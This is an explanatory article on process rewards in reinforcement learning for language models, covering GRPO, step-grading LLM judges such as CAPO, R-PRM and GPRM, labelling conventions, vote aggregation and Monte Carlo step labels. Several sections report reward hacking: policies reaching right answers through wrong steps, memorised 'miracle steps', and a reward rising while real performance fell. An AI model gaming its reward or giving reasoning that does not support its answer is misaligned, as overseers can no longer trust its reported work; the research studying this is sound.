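# Language models as one-pass judges of reasoning steps, and their use as a source of training reward

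## What is a process reward, and why grade the steps of a solution?

A process reward is a signal for training a language model, based on the individual steps of a solution the model has written. An outcome reward depends only on the result, which in mathematics usually means whether the final answer is right. Both are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Outcome rewards are easy to compute, since a short program can compare two answers. Process rewards require a person or a model that can find the mistakes in a solution. For some years, human experts did this, or classifiers trained on their labels. More recently, language models have taken over the work, and a language model can read a whole solution once and list the steps that are wrong.

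### Training on the final answer

A reasoning model writes out its working before or together with its answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, and it can be divided into steps, often at line breaks. The model generates it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It writes several solutions to the same problem, a grader gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of the better solutions more probable. If the reward comes from a fixed rule, such as checking the boxed answer against the correct one, the procedure is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

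A popular algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem it samples a group of solutions and converts the reward of each into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses groups of 16 solutions. Suppose 4 are right and earn 1, and 12 are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The right solutions have the larger advantage in absolute terms because they are rarer. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, no reward differs from the mean and the group provides no training signal, which is why *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only mixed groups. The algorithm then raises or lowers the probability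 of each token according to the advantage. It limits how much a single update can gain from the change and penalizes drift from a reference model.

GRPO gives every token of a solution the same advantage. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate at each token how well the solution is going. GRPO saves compute by replacing this network with the group's average reward as the baseline, but this removes the only component that could give tokens in the same solution different advantages.

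### One number for every token

Consider a word problem. Mia buys 4 notebooks at 6 dollars each and 3 pens at 2 dollars each, gets 10% off, and pays with 50 dollars. How much change does she receive? The goods cost 30 dollars, the discount brings that to 27, and the change is 23. Suppose a policy writes this instead:

1. The notebooks cost 4 × 6 = 24 dollars.
2. The pens cost 3 × 2 = 5 dollars.
3. The total is 24 + 5 = 29 dollars.
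4. The discount is 2.90 dollars, so she pays 31.90 dollars.
5. The change is 50 − 31.90 = 18.10 dollars.

Step 2 contains a miscalculation, and step 4 adds the discount instead of subtracting it. The arithmetic in steps 3 and 5 is correct but uses wrong numbers. A rule that compares 18.10 with 23 gives the solution a reward of 0. In the group of 16 above, every token in this solution then has an advantage of −0.58, so the update discourages the correct first step as much as the error in step 4.

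This is the credit assignment problem: working out which of many actions deserve credit or blame for a result. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes it to sparsity, since an outcome reward is zero at every token except the last. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, in which two wrong solutions receive the same reward even if one contains a single mistake and the other is wrong almost throughout.

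Given enough samples, however, an outcome reward does separate good steps from bad ones statistically. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a step that all 16 solutions share receives roughly no net reinforcement, while a step that occurs only in wrong solutions is discouraged. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) shows mathematically that this mechanism can fail if the starting model is poor, because correct intermediate steps then lead to correct answers too seldom, and training can settle on a bad strategy even for very simple tasks. With a strong starting model, outcome rewards already work well, so a process reward has to improve on them. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a policy trained only on rule-based rewards for the answer and its format went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students.

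### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Averaging helps less when a solution contains a wrong step but still reaches the right answer. If the policy had written 3 × 2 = 5, then stated the total as 30 and done the rest correctly, it would have arrived at 23 and earned the full reward, and the update would have made "3 × 2 = 5" more likely. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, call this outcome reward hacking. Reward hacking in general means raising the measured reward without getting better at the task it is meant to measure.

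Solutions to hard problems often reach the right answer through a wrong step. For the *ProcessBench* test set, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics look for the first error in solutions by open models of the Qwen and Llama families. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share that contained a wrong step was 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% on the competition problems of the MATH collection, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of largely Olympiad-level problems. The fault persists in stronger models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 79 difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a reasoning error in 24 of the 154 that reached the right answer. That count is uncertain, because the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases.

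A model may reach the right answer through a broken derivation because it had the answer before it began. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies solutions that jump to the correct answer without a valid derivation. In one experiment, models had to answer without any working, and the right answer was among their 64 most likely candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the dataset. The figure was 83% for problems where a model had made such a jump, compared with 63% for other right answers with faulty reasoning. Sixty-four guesses is a generous allowance, but the gap between 83% and 63% is consistent with models using memorised answers to make up for failed reasoning.

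There is some evidence that training on outcomes makes reasoning worse. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), accuracy on problems that combine images and text rose from 51% to 54% under an outcome reward, while the share of solutions whose reasoning did not match their answer grew from 6% to 19% in the later part of training. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems on which the reasoning behind right answers stays poor throughout training, as graded by another language model. A process reward is one remedy, but supervised training before RLVR can also help. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a little of it on good reasoning traces was enough for reasoning quality to improve during ordinary RLVR.

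The case for grading steps is simpler for proofs, because there is often no final answer to compare and a grader has to read the argument. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from recent mathematical Olympiads, and 78.5% of its samples are open-ended in this sense.

### From step scorers to judges

A process reward model (PRM) is any model that assesses the individual steps of a solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides most of the field into discriminative and generative models. A discriminative PRM, or step scorer, is a classifier that outputs only a number for each step, typically between 0 and 1. The first PRMs were of this kind. A generative PRM, or judge, is a language model that gives its verdicts in words, with or without a written critique.

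*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of training signal on a language task. On grade-school problems, a model trained only on final answers got 23.5% wrong, and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% from the first model contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% from the second, though disagreement among raters left wide margins of error around both figures. However, a reward model trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right still learned to judge steps. It agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time, apparently because checking steps was easier to learn than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that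 this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

The following year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) studied the question on harder problems and with far more data. Human labellers working for OpenAI produced about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. In most of the data they stopped at the first wrong step. This reduced the labour and made the comparison with outcome labels fair, because the step labels on a wrong solution then added only the location of the first mistake. The paper tests its reward models by best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one to submit. On 500 problems from MATH, the PRM's picks were right 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with N at 100, the PRM reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8%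 for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, but a smaller experiment with identical solutions gave the same ranking.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to easier credit assignment. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so a label that locates the error is much more informative than one that only marks the solution wrong. They also suggest that the earlier study found so little difference in final answers because it had much less step-level data. They did not train the generator with reinforcement learning, so their result shows that step labels make a better selector of finished solutions but leaves open whether they make a better reward.

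Researchers turned to generative models in 2024, when Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to write a critique of a solution and then answer yes or no to whether it was correct. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost 10 dollars *each*, with 20% off for the pair, but the solution overlooks "each" and counts 8 dollars for both instead of 16. A conventional scorer gave this solution 0.999 out of 1, while the generative verifier identified the error in its critique and gave it 0.0015. The researchers chose this example, but using the verifier to select solutions also raised the share of grade-school problems that Gemini 1.0 Pro solved from 73% to 93.4%. The verifier's final verdict still concerned the solution as a whole. A year later, Xie and colleagues prompted an ordinary language model to list all the wrong steps of a solution and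 used the list in training. A model that does this in a single reading, as theirs did, is called a one-pass judge.

Between those two papers, *DeepSeek-R1*, one of the field's most influential projects, decided against using neural reward models for reasoning, whether they graded outcomes or steps, because such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training and take substantial resources to retrain. The paper documents reward hacking in a different kind of reward model, one for helpfulness, where the reward rose during training while performance on programming contests fell. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, the team had tried process rewards early on but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct.

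### Which steps count as wrong

Part of the last difficulty remains even for skilled graders. In Mia's case, graders can agree about the arithmetic and still disagree about which steps to mark, because steps 3 and 5 do the right thing with the wrong numbers. Researchers use three conventions for choosing which steps to mark.

| Step | First-error labels | Own-merit labels | Strict labels |
|---|---|---|---|
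| 1. 4 × 6 = 24 | right | right | right |
| 2. 3 × 2 = 5 | **wrong** | **wrong** | **wrong** |
| 3. Total 29 | no label | right | **wrong** |
| 4. Discount added, 31.90 | no label | **wrong** | **wrong** |
| 5. Change 18.10 | no label | right | **wrong** |

First-error labels mark only the earliest mistake, so they don't record the second independent mistake, in step 4. Zheng and colleagues chose them for ProcessBench because they regard the correctness of anything after the first error as debatable. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) goes further and deletes the later steps from its data.

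Own-merit labels mark each step that is itself faulty, given what came before it. Xie and colleagues use this convention, which suits a reward meant to penalize only the mistakes themselves. A policy should not be penalized for correctly computing 24 + 5 = 29, even if that step relies on an earlier error. Strict labels also mark every step that depends on an earlier error. Pandit and colleagues adopted them from mathematical competitions, where full points require the entire solution to be correct. Some schemes are detailed enough to support either kind of label. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025), for example, uses a separate category for errors that a step inherits from earlier ones.

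All three conventions give the same answer on whether a solution contains an error and where the first one is. They differ only on the steps after that, so the choice of convention can change how good a judge looks. A judge that returns "step 2" for Mia's solution gets a perfect score under first-error labels, misses one of two mistakes under own-merit labels, and misses three of four wrong steps under strict labels.

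Grading rules vary in how strictly they treat the steps after a mistake. Uesato and colleagues counted every step after the first major mistake as wrong, even steps that didn't depend on it. If the solution had made its mistake about the pens first, their rule would also have marked 4 × 6 = 24 wrong. This rule is especially unsuitable for long reasoning traces, in which models often correct earlier mistakes. If step 4 had read "wait, 3 × 2 is 6, so the total is 30", the rule would have marked it wrong even though it would have been the best step in the solution. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore labels a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts afresh without one.

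## How does one pass over a solution flag every wrong step?

A general-purpose language model can produce own-merit labels, without experts or a model trained as a grader. In CAPO (Credit Assignment Policy Optimization), Xie and colleagues show such a model the finished solution and ask for the numbers of the wrong steps. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judges policies with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct judges policies with 1 and 3 billion, so the judge is roughly ten to seventy times the size of the policy. Xie and colleagues rely on this gap, arguing that a much stronger model can guide a weaker one as a teacher guides a student. Their argument gives little reason to expect the method to work when the policy is itself among the strongest models available.

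### From a finished solution to a list of numbers

After the policy writes a solution, a program splits the text at every blank line and puts each piece between two numbered tags. It then assembles a prompt from the problem, a reference solution, the tagged solution and a paragraph of instructions. The judge is to act as a math teacher and first answer yes or no to whether the whole solution is correct. If the answer is no, the judge should check every step independently, and it may not call a step wrong only because that step uses an earlier wrong result. It then writes the numbers of the wrong steps between two markers so that the program can find them.

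For Mia's purchase, the judge would receive the problem, a reference solution ending in 23 dollars, and the policy's five steps ending in 18.10. An ideal reply is "No" followed by the numbers of the steps that are themselves faulty, 2 and 4. The program turns the reply into the set {2, 4} and finds the tokens in those steps, so that the training algorithm can give them a lower reward than the rest.

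Real replies can be much worse. In one example from Xie and colleagues, the problem is to find the v for which (−21 − √301)/10 is a root of 5x² + 21x + v. The answer is 7. The policy's solution substitutes the root into the equation and, in step 3, turns a plus sign into a minus. In step 8 it makes an unrelated mistake, adding the numerators of fractions over 10 and 100 without converting to a common denominator. A list that judged each step on its own merits would therefore contain 3 and 8. The judge instead blames step 5 for the sign and also lists steps 6 and 7, although the algebra in all three follows correctly from step 3. Its explanation is that the error carries through the subsequent steps, which is reasoning the instructions rule out. Its corrected version of step 5 is algebraically identical to the original. A single example can't establish an error rate, but this judge had at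 least 70 billion parameters and was given the reference solution in its prompt.

### Verdict first or critique first

The order of the questions matters for solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. If the judge marks a solution correct because its final answer matches the reference, it returns an empty list without checking the steps. Xie and colleagues give an example in which two players each roll a twenty-sided die, and the problem is to count the rolls where each number is a factor of the other. This happens only when the numbers are equal, so the answer is 20. One of the policy's solutions excludes the number 1 and counts the numbers from 2 to 20, which should give 19, but it still arrives at 20. CAPO's reward has a separate level for a right answer with a faulty process, but a judge that follows the prompt can use it only by first declaring a solution with the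 right answer incorrect. Asking about the steps before the whole solution would remove this obstacle.

Xie and colleagues end their instructions with "Please give your answer directly", so the judge writes its list without first writing out its checks. A language model writes one token at a time, so the explanation in the quadratic example could not have improved the list that came before it. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite order. Its judge first reviews the earlier steps, explains what the current step does, traces where its numbers come from, looks for contradictions and rechecks any calculation, for instance by reversing it. It then writes yes or no.

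Other prompts lie between these two. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a judge give a verdict and a rationale for each step. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reproduces one format that labels each step only "correct" or "incorrect", and another that outputs only the index of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. A short output takes little compute and is easy for a program to read, while a long critique sometimes never reaches a verdict. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that untrained reasoning models used as judges could get stuck in loops, or start solving the problem themselves instead of checking the solution. With one 14-billion-parameter model, accurate critiques mostly stayed under 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones clustered at 7,000 to 8,000. CAPO limits its judge to 2,048 tokens, which is enough for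 a direct answer but would cut off many critiques of this kind.

### With or without the reference solution

Xie and colleagues argue that a judge given a reference solution has the right result and only has to trace where the policy's solution departed from it, rather than assess the argument in isolation. In Mia's case, the judge could compare the policy's total of 29 dollars with the reference's 30 and work backwards to the mistake about the pens. But the same comparison could lead it to flag step 3, where the wrong total first appears, even though the addition there is right. A reference is also less useful when the policy has used a different method.

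To test whether reference solutions help the judge, Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with and without them in the judge's prompt. The two versions averaged 38.0% and 37.9% accuracy over seven benchmarks. The researchers suspect that reference solutions can confuse the judge when they are written very differently from the policy's own. The experiment didn't compare the judge's lists of wrong steps with and without a reference, so the judge may still locate errors better with one. Even without references in the prompt, CAPO needs problems with known answers, because the other part of its reward is a rule-based check of the final answer. *ScalePRM* comes closer to working without known answers, since its judge has no access to them.

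### Where one step ends and the next begins

The judge can only flag whole steps, and the program treats each paragraph as one step. If the policy had written Mia's whole solution as one paragraph, flagging it would have penalized every token, as an outcome reward does. If steps 2 and 3 had shared a paragraph, flagging it would have penalized the correct addition along with the miscalculation.

There is no consensus on what counts as a step. *TRACES* (2026) distinguishes four ways of dividing a trace: by token or sentence, at a delimiter such as a blank line, dynamically (for example, where the model's uncertainty changes), and by prompting a model to do it. Delimiters are the most common choice. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that few researchers have tested the choice empirically. The paper supports line breaks mainly with indirect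 evidence. Lightman and colleagues used them for their large human-labelled dataset, which suggests that line breaks often coincide with the end of a subgoal.

Blank lines often don't divide a solution into coherent steps. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) objects that they can separate an equation from its explanation, and teaches the policy to divide its own reasoning into coherent chunks. In the quadratic example, three of the 13 pieces are phrases such as "Further simplification leads to:", which contain nothing to check, and the equations they introduce are in the pieces that follow. When a model uses single line breaks, or few breaks of any kind, several steps can end up in one piece.

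*Reasoning Jury* (2026) proposes cutting at a blank line only if the text before it ends with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This keeps an equation together with the phrase that introduces it. However, it would also merge all 13 pieces of the quadratic solution into one, because only the last ends in such a mark. The rule suits prose with occasional formulas better than a column of equations.

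A language model could make more sensible cuts. Xie and colleagues suggest having the judge divide the solution and assess the steps in the same pass. *Reasoning Jury* cautions that the cuts change from one sample to the next and that the model may alter the text while copying it. To compute a training reward, the program has to match each flagged step to the exact tokens that the policy wrote, which fails if the wording has changed. Votes on step 4 from several critiques can also be combined only if step 4 is the same passage in all of them.

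### One call for each step

The main alternative to a single pass is to ask about each step separately. R-PRM, a judge developed by She and colleagues, receives the problem, the steps so far and the current step. By default it writes ten independent analyses of each step. The step's score is the probability of "yes" after each analysis, averaged over all ten. Mia's five steps would therefore take 50 generations.

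A separate call leaves room for a thorough check, including for errors that show up only when a step is compared with earlier ones. One of the problems in *R-PRM* asks for the smallest two-digit prime that does not give another prime when its digits are reversed. The answer is 19, because 91 = 7 × 13. The solution notes that 19 is prime but does not reverse it. It then moves on to 23 and correctly finds that 32 is not prime, but 23 is not the smallest such prime. R-PRM rejected this step after going back over the earlier ones and finding the missed candidate, 19.

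ThinkPRM, the judge developed by Khalifa and colleagues, generates one long critique per solution, checking the steps in order. The critiques in its training data were generated with a prompt that included an instruction to stop at the first wrong step. Stopping there is enough for choosing among finished solutions, which only requires knowing whether each one contains an error. But if the reward is meant to penalize every mistake, including the one in Mia's step 4, the critique has to continue past the first wrong step.

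Khalifa and colleagues observed that once their judge had called a step wrong, it became more likely to call the following steps wrong too. They call this step label interference and attribute it to the way language models generate text, with each verdict depending on the ones already written. They don't measure the effect. Some of the extra flags would be justified under strict labels, but under own-merit labels the effect directly causes false alarms. CAPO tries to suppress it by instructing the judge to assess each step independently. Judging each step in a separate call avoids it if the judge doesn't see its earlier verdicts, as in R-PRM.

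The number of generations differs widely between these designs. The table assumes ten-step solutions and a training group of 16 solutions, the size CAPO uses. It also includes GPRM, a judge that makes one call per step but reads the whole solution each time.

| Judge | What it reads for each verdict | Generations per solution | Generations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO, one critique | whole solution | 1 | 16 |
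| CAPO, four critiques | whole solution | 4 | 64 |
| ThinkPRM, one critique | whole solution | 1 | 16 |
| GPRM | whole solution and its own earlier verdicts | 10 | 160 |
| R-PRM, ten analyses per step | solution up to the current step | 100 | 1,600 |

Judging each step in a separate call also requires more reading. For a solution with ten steps of 50 tokens each, one pass reads 500 solution tokens. Ten separate calls read 2,750 in total if each covers the solution up to the current step, or 5,000 if each covers the whole solution. Software that stores the shared beginning of the prompts can avoid some of this work.

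Xie and colleagues present CAPO's single call as an advantage over process reward models in general, which they say need several calls per solution. Judges like R-PRM do need several, but a step scorer, as Khalifa and colleagues describe it, reads a solution and produces a score for each step. Calls also differ in how much computation they take. Generating a token with a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 18 times as much computation as with a 4-billion-parameter model, the size of the smaller GPRM model. CAPO's single pass therefore takes little computation mainly because the judge's answer is short.

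### What the later steps reveal

A judge that reads only up to the current step can't take into account how the solution uses that step later. Suppose a policy writes "Say the pens cost 5 dollars", then drops the idea because it contradicts the price of 2 dollars each. The first sentence looks like an error unless the judge also reads what follows, which shows that the policy was testing a guess.

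Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, measured how much this matters. Their Global Perspective Process Reward Model receives the problem, the earlier steps with its verdicts on them, the current step, and all later steps. It checks whether the current step agrees with the earlier ones, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it still helps answer the question, and whether it is itself correct. Its verdict becomes part of the input for the next step, so the calls for one solution must run one after another, whereas R-PRM's can run in parallel.

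Without the later steps, the model located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, pointed to the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. When it could see the later steps, it pointed to the wrong step in 15.7% of cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop largely to the model no longer mistaking detours like the one above for the first error.

Their other tests complicate the result. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error, withholding the later steps lowered the balanced F1 score from 72.3 to 56.3. This score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. On PRMBench, the task also includes finding the remaining wrong steps, which is closer to what a training reward needs. There, withholding the later steps lowered the score only from 72.9 to 71.6. Withholding only the earlier verdicts lowered the ProcessBench score to 61.1. But the earlier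 verdicts didn't help when the later steps were missing, since the model scored 56.3 with the earlier verdicts and 57.0 without either.

This favours a one-pass judge, which already reads the complete solution before giving any verdict and so needs no extra computation to include the later steps. In GPRM, including them increased the number of tokens per problem by 9.6% and the time from 12.5 to 17.8 seconds. The increase is much larger in a search that chooses among candidate steps while the solution is unfinished, because the policy has to complete every candidate before GPRM can judge it, which took 71.7% more tokens. A reward for finished solutions doesn't require these extra completions.

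The finding doesn't show whether one generation is enough for all the verdicts, because GPRM still analyzes each step in a separate call. It may also overstate the value of the later steps. Zhang and colleagues appear to have withheld them from a model trained to expect them, so some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar input. Seeing the later steps can also mislead a judge. If the final answer is 18.10 and the reference has 23, the judge has evidence of an error before it has found the mistake, and it may flag a step that is only a plausible source, much as the judge in the quadratic example did.

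### Several critiques and a vote

The judge samples its words with some randomness, so it can return different lists for the same solution. CAPO uses this variation by requesting k critiques, usually four, and combining them. Suppose four critiques of Mia's solution return {2, 4}, {2, 4, 5}, {2} and {2, 3, 4}. Step 2 then gets four votes, step 4 gets three, and steps 3 and 5 get one each.

Xie and colleagues compare several ways of combining the lists. Intersection keeps only the steps that all k critiques flag, here {2}. Majority voting keeps those with at least k/2 votes, which gives the correct list, {2, 4}. Union keeps every step with at least one vote, which gives {2, 3, 4, 5}. Averaging scales each step's penalty by its share of the votes, so step 2 receives the full penalty, step 4 three quarters of it, and steps 3 and 5 one quarter each.

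How well a rule works depends on how often a single critique errs. Suppose each critique flags a correct step with probability 0.2 and a real error with probability 0.7, independently of the others. All four critiques then flag a correct step with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, and at least one does with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. Majority voting flags a correct step with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ − 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.18, where the subtracted terms are the chances of no vote and of exactly one vote. The same calculations with 0.7 give the chance of catching a real error. For a solution with one wrong step out of ten, the last column of the table uses these rates to give the expected number of correct flags as a share of all flags.

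| Rule | Votes needed | Correct step flagged | Real error caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single critique | 1 of 1 | 20% | 70% | 28% |
| Union | 1 of 4 | 59% | 99% | 16% |
| Majority, as in CAPO | 2 of 4 | 18% | 92% | 36% |
| More than half | 3 of 4 | 2.7% | 65% | 73% |
| Intersection | 4 of 4 | 0.2% | 24% | 94% |

One wrong step in ten is not unusual. In the 1,000 examples on which Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM, 7.7% of the steps were wrong. When errors are this rare, even a modest rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than right ones, and under majority voting nearly two thirds of the flags would fall on correct steps. CAPO's version of the rule is lenient because a tie of two votes out of four is enough to flag a step. It catches many more errors than a single critique but raises almost as many false alarms. Requiring a third vote would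 remove most of the false alarms but would miss about a third of the errors.

As the number of critiques grows, union flags more steps and intersection flags fewer. With eight critiques, union would flag 83% of correct steps, and intersection would catch only 6% of real errors. Majority voting improves on both measures, flagging 5.6% of correct steps and catching 94% of errors. Averaging does not change the expected penalty, which stays at 0.2 of the full amount for a correct step and 0.7 for a wrong one, but averaging four critiques halves the penalty's standard deviation compared with using one.

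In CAPO's training runs, intersection worked best for the two smallest policies and majority voting for the two larger ones. With intersection, eight critiques also gave better results than four, which would be surprising if the rule then caught only 6% of errors. It probably catches more, because the critiques come from the same model and tend to share its mistakes, so they are far from independent. CAPO's opening question links them further. A critique that begins by calling the solution correct flags no steps, and under intersection one such critique clears every step.

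## How are these judges trained, and where do the step labels come from?

CAPO's judge is a general-purpose model that was not trained as a grader. Most other judges are trained on solutions with labeled steps. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the central challenge for process reward models is getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation.

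Human labels record whether a step is correct, which is what a judge is supposed to report, but they are expensive. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 labels, known as PRM800K, which cover only about 12,000 problems according to *ScalePRM*. Later projects either reuse these labels or replace the expert labelers with an automatic method.

### Labels from continuations

The most common automatic method doesn't inspect the step at all. A language model, the completer, receives the problem and the solution up to the step in question, and finishes the solution several times. A program then compares the final answers with the known one. This is called Monte Carlo estimation because it estimates a probability by random sampling. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, a different group from CAPO's, give the two usual ways of turning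 the results into a label. If c of K continuations reach the right answer, then

soft estimate = c ÷ K

hard estimate = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a completer continues Mia's solution eight times from step 2, which contains the miscalculation 3 × 2 = 5. Six continuations use the wrong 5 and fail. In the other two, the completer corrects the product to 6 and reaches 23. The soft estimate is 0.25 and the hard estimate is 1, so under hard labels the miscalculation enters the training data as a correct step. The opposite error occurs on difficult problems, where a correct step gets a 0 if the completer never reaches the right answer.

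Sampling more continuations makes a correct step less likely to be labeled 0, but it makes a mistaken step more likely to be labeled 1. If the completer reaches the right answer from a step with probability p, the hard estimate is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, where K is the number of continuations. For p = 0.1 and K = 8, this is 0.57, whether the step is a correct one in a difficult problem or a mistake that the completer occasionally repairs. With 128 continuations, the correct step is almost always labeled 1, but the probability that a mistake repaired only 2% of the time is also labeled 1 rises from 0.15 to 0.92.

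Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Eight continuations from each step of a 16-step solution add up to 128. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier system, OmegaPRM, reduces this number by using binary search to find the first error. If any continuation from the middle of a wrong solution reaches the right answer, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A 16-step solution then needs only four tests, or 32 continuations. This method has the same weakness as the hard estimate, because a single continuation that repairs an earlier mistake sends the search into the wrong half.

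### Correct steps and promising steps

The best-known criticism of Monte Carlo labels comes from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they argue that continuations measure how likely a solution is to succeed from the current step, whereas a PRM should assess whether that step is correct. The team discovered the problem in its own work, after generating six to eight solutions for each of about 500,000 problems and labelling each step using eight continuations. A step scorer trained on these labels had a balanced F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error, while one trained on the much smaller PRM800K scored 56.5.

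The team then compared three sources of labels. The second source was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which checked the steps of the same 860,000 solutions that had Monte Carlo labels. The table's columns range from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to two largely Olympiad-level sets, and the figures are balanced F1 scores.

| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
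| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human experts | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The first two rows differ only in the labels. The human labels were made on different solutions, so part of their lead could come from the solutions. Monte Carlo labels did best on grade-school problems, where a completer usually succeeds from a correct step, and very badly on Olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, the scorer trained on them accepted only 54.4% of the correct solutions, while the scorer trained on the language model's labels accepted 95.4%. One would expect this gap if Monte Carlo labeling had given a 0 to many correct steps in difficult problems.

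The order reversed when the team used the same scorers to pick one of eight solutions. The scorer trained on Monte Carlo labels did best, with 65.9% right answers, and the one trained on human labels did worst, with 64.9%. All three did worse than a simple majority vote, which got 66.2%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain that this test checks only the final answer. A scorer is therefore not penalized for overlooking faulty reasoning behind a right answer, and being stricter can lower its score.

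Xie, Xu and colleagues compared the labels with human ones. On a test portion of PRM800K, hard estimates from eight continuations matched the human label on only 61% to 67% of steps. Larger completers were no better. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 63%, while one with 1.5 billion parameters reached 67%. A stronger model fails less often after a correct step, but it also corrects more mistakes. The researchers therefore had a second model read the successful continuations and disregard those that explicitly corrected the step being labelled. This raised agreement to only 67% to 71%.

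The Qwen team's remedy was consensus filtering, which kept a solution only if the continuations and the language model agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed, and a scorer trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the language model's labels for the full set. The 7-billion-parameter scorer that the team eventually released, also trained on filtered labels, scored 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter model that had checked the labels. A trained model can thus outperform the model that checked its labels, probably because the continuations and the language model err for different reasons and seldom agree on the same wrong step.

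Soft and hard estimates gave similar results on unfiltered data, but hard estimates were clearly better on filtered data. A soft estimate gives a correct step in a difficult problem a low value, which makes it harder for the scorer to learn to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

### Critiques that agree with the experts

Training a judge to write critiques requires example critiques, but PRM800K contains only labels. To train ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write several critiques of solutions from PRM800K. They kept a critique only if a program could extract a verdict for each step, every verdict matched the human label, and the text stayed under a length limit. For Mia's solution, they would keep a critique that accepted step 1 and rejected step 2, but discard one that accepted step 2 and rejected step 3. They then fine-tuned their models to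 reproduce the remaining critiques token by token.

They collected 1,000 critiques this way, using about 8,000 human labels, or 1% of PRM800K. Fine-tuning the largest, 32-billion-parameter model took 4.5 hours on one GPU. The smallest, 1.5-billion-parameter model gained more than 70 points of balanced F1 on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the models mostly learned to apply abilities they already had, and partly just learned to reach a verdict.

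The filter needs labels for the individual steps. For comparison, Khalifa and colleagues tried a looser filter that kept every critique whose verdict on the last step matched whether the final answer was right. This produced 128,000 critiques instead of 65,000, but the judge trained on them was substantially worse at guiding a search for solutions. A critique can pass the looser filter even if it marks the wrong step as incorrect or misses the error until the end. Even the strict filter compares only verdicts, so a critique that reaches the right verdicts by bad reasoning can pass, as the researchers acknowledge.

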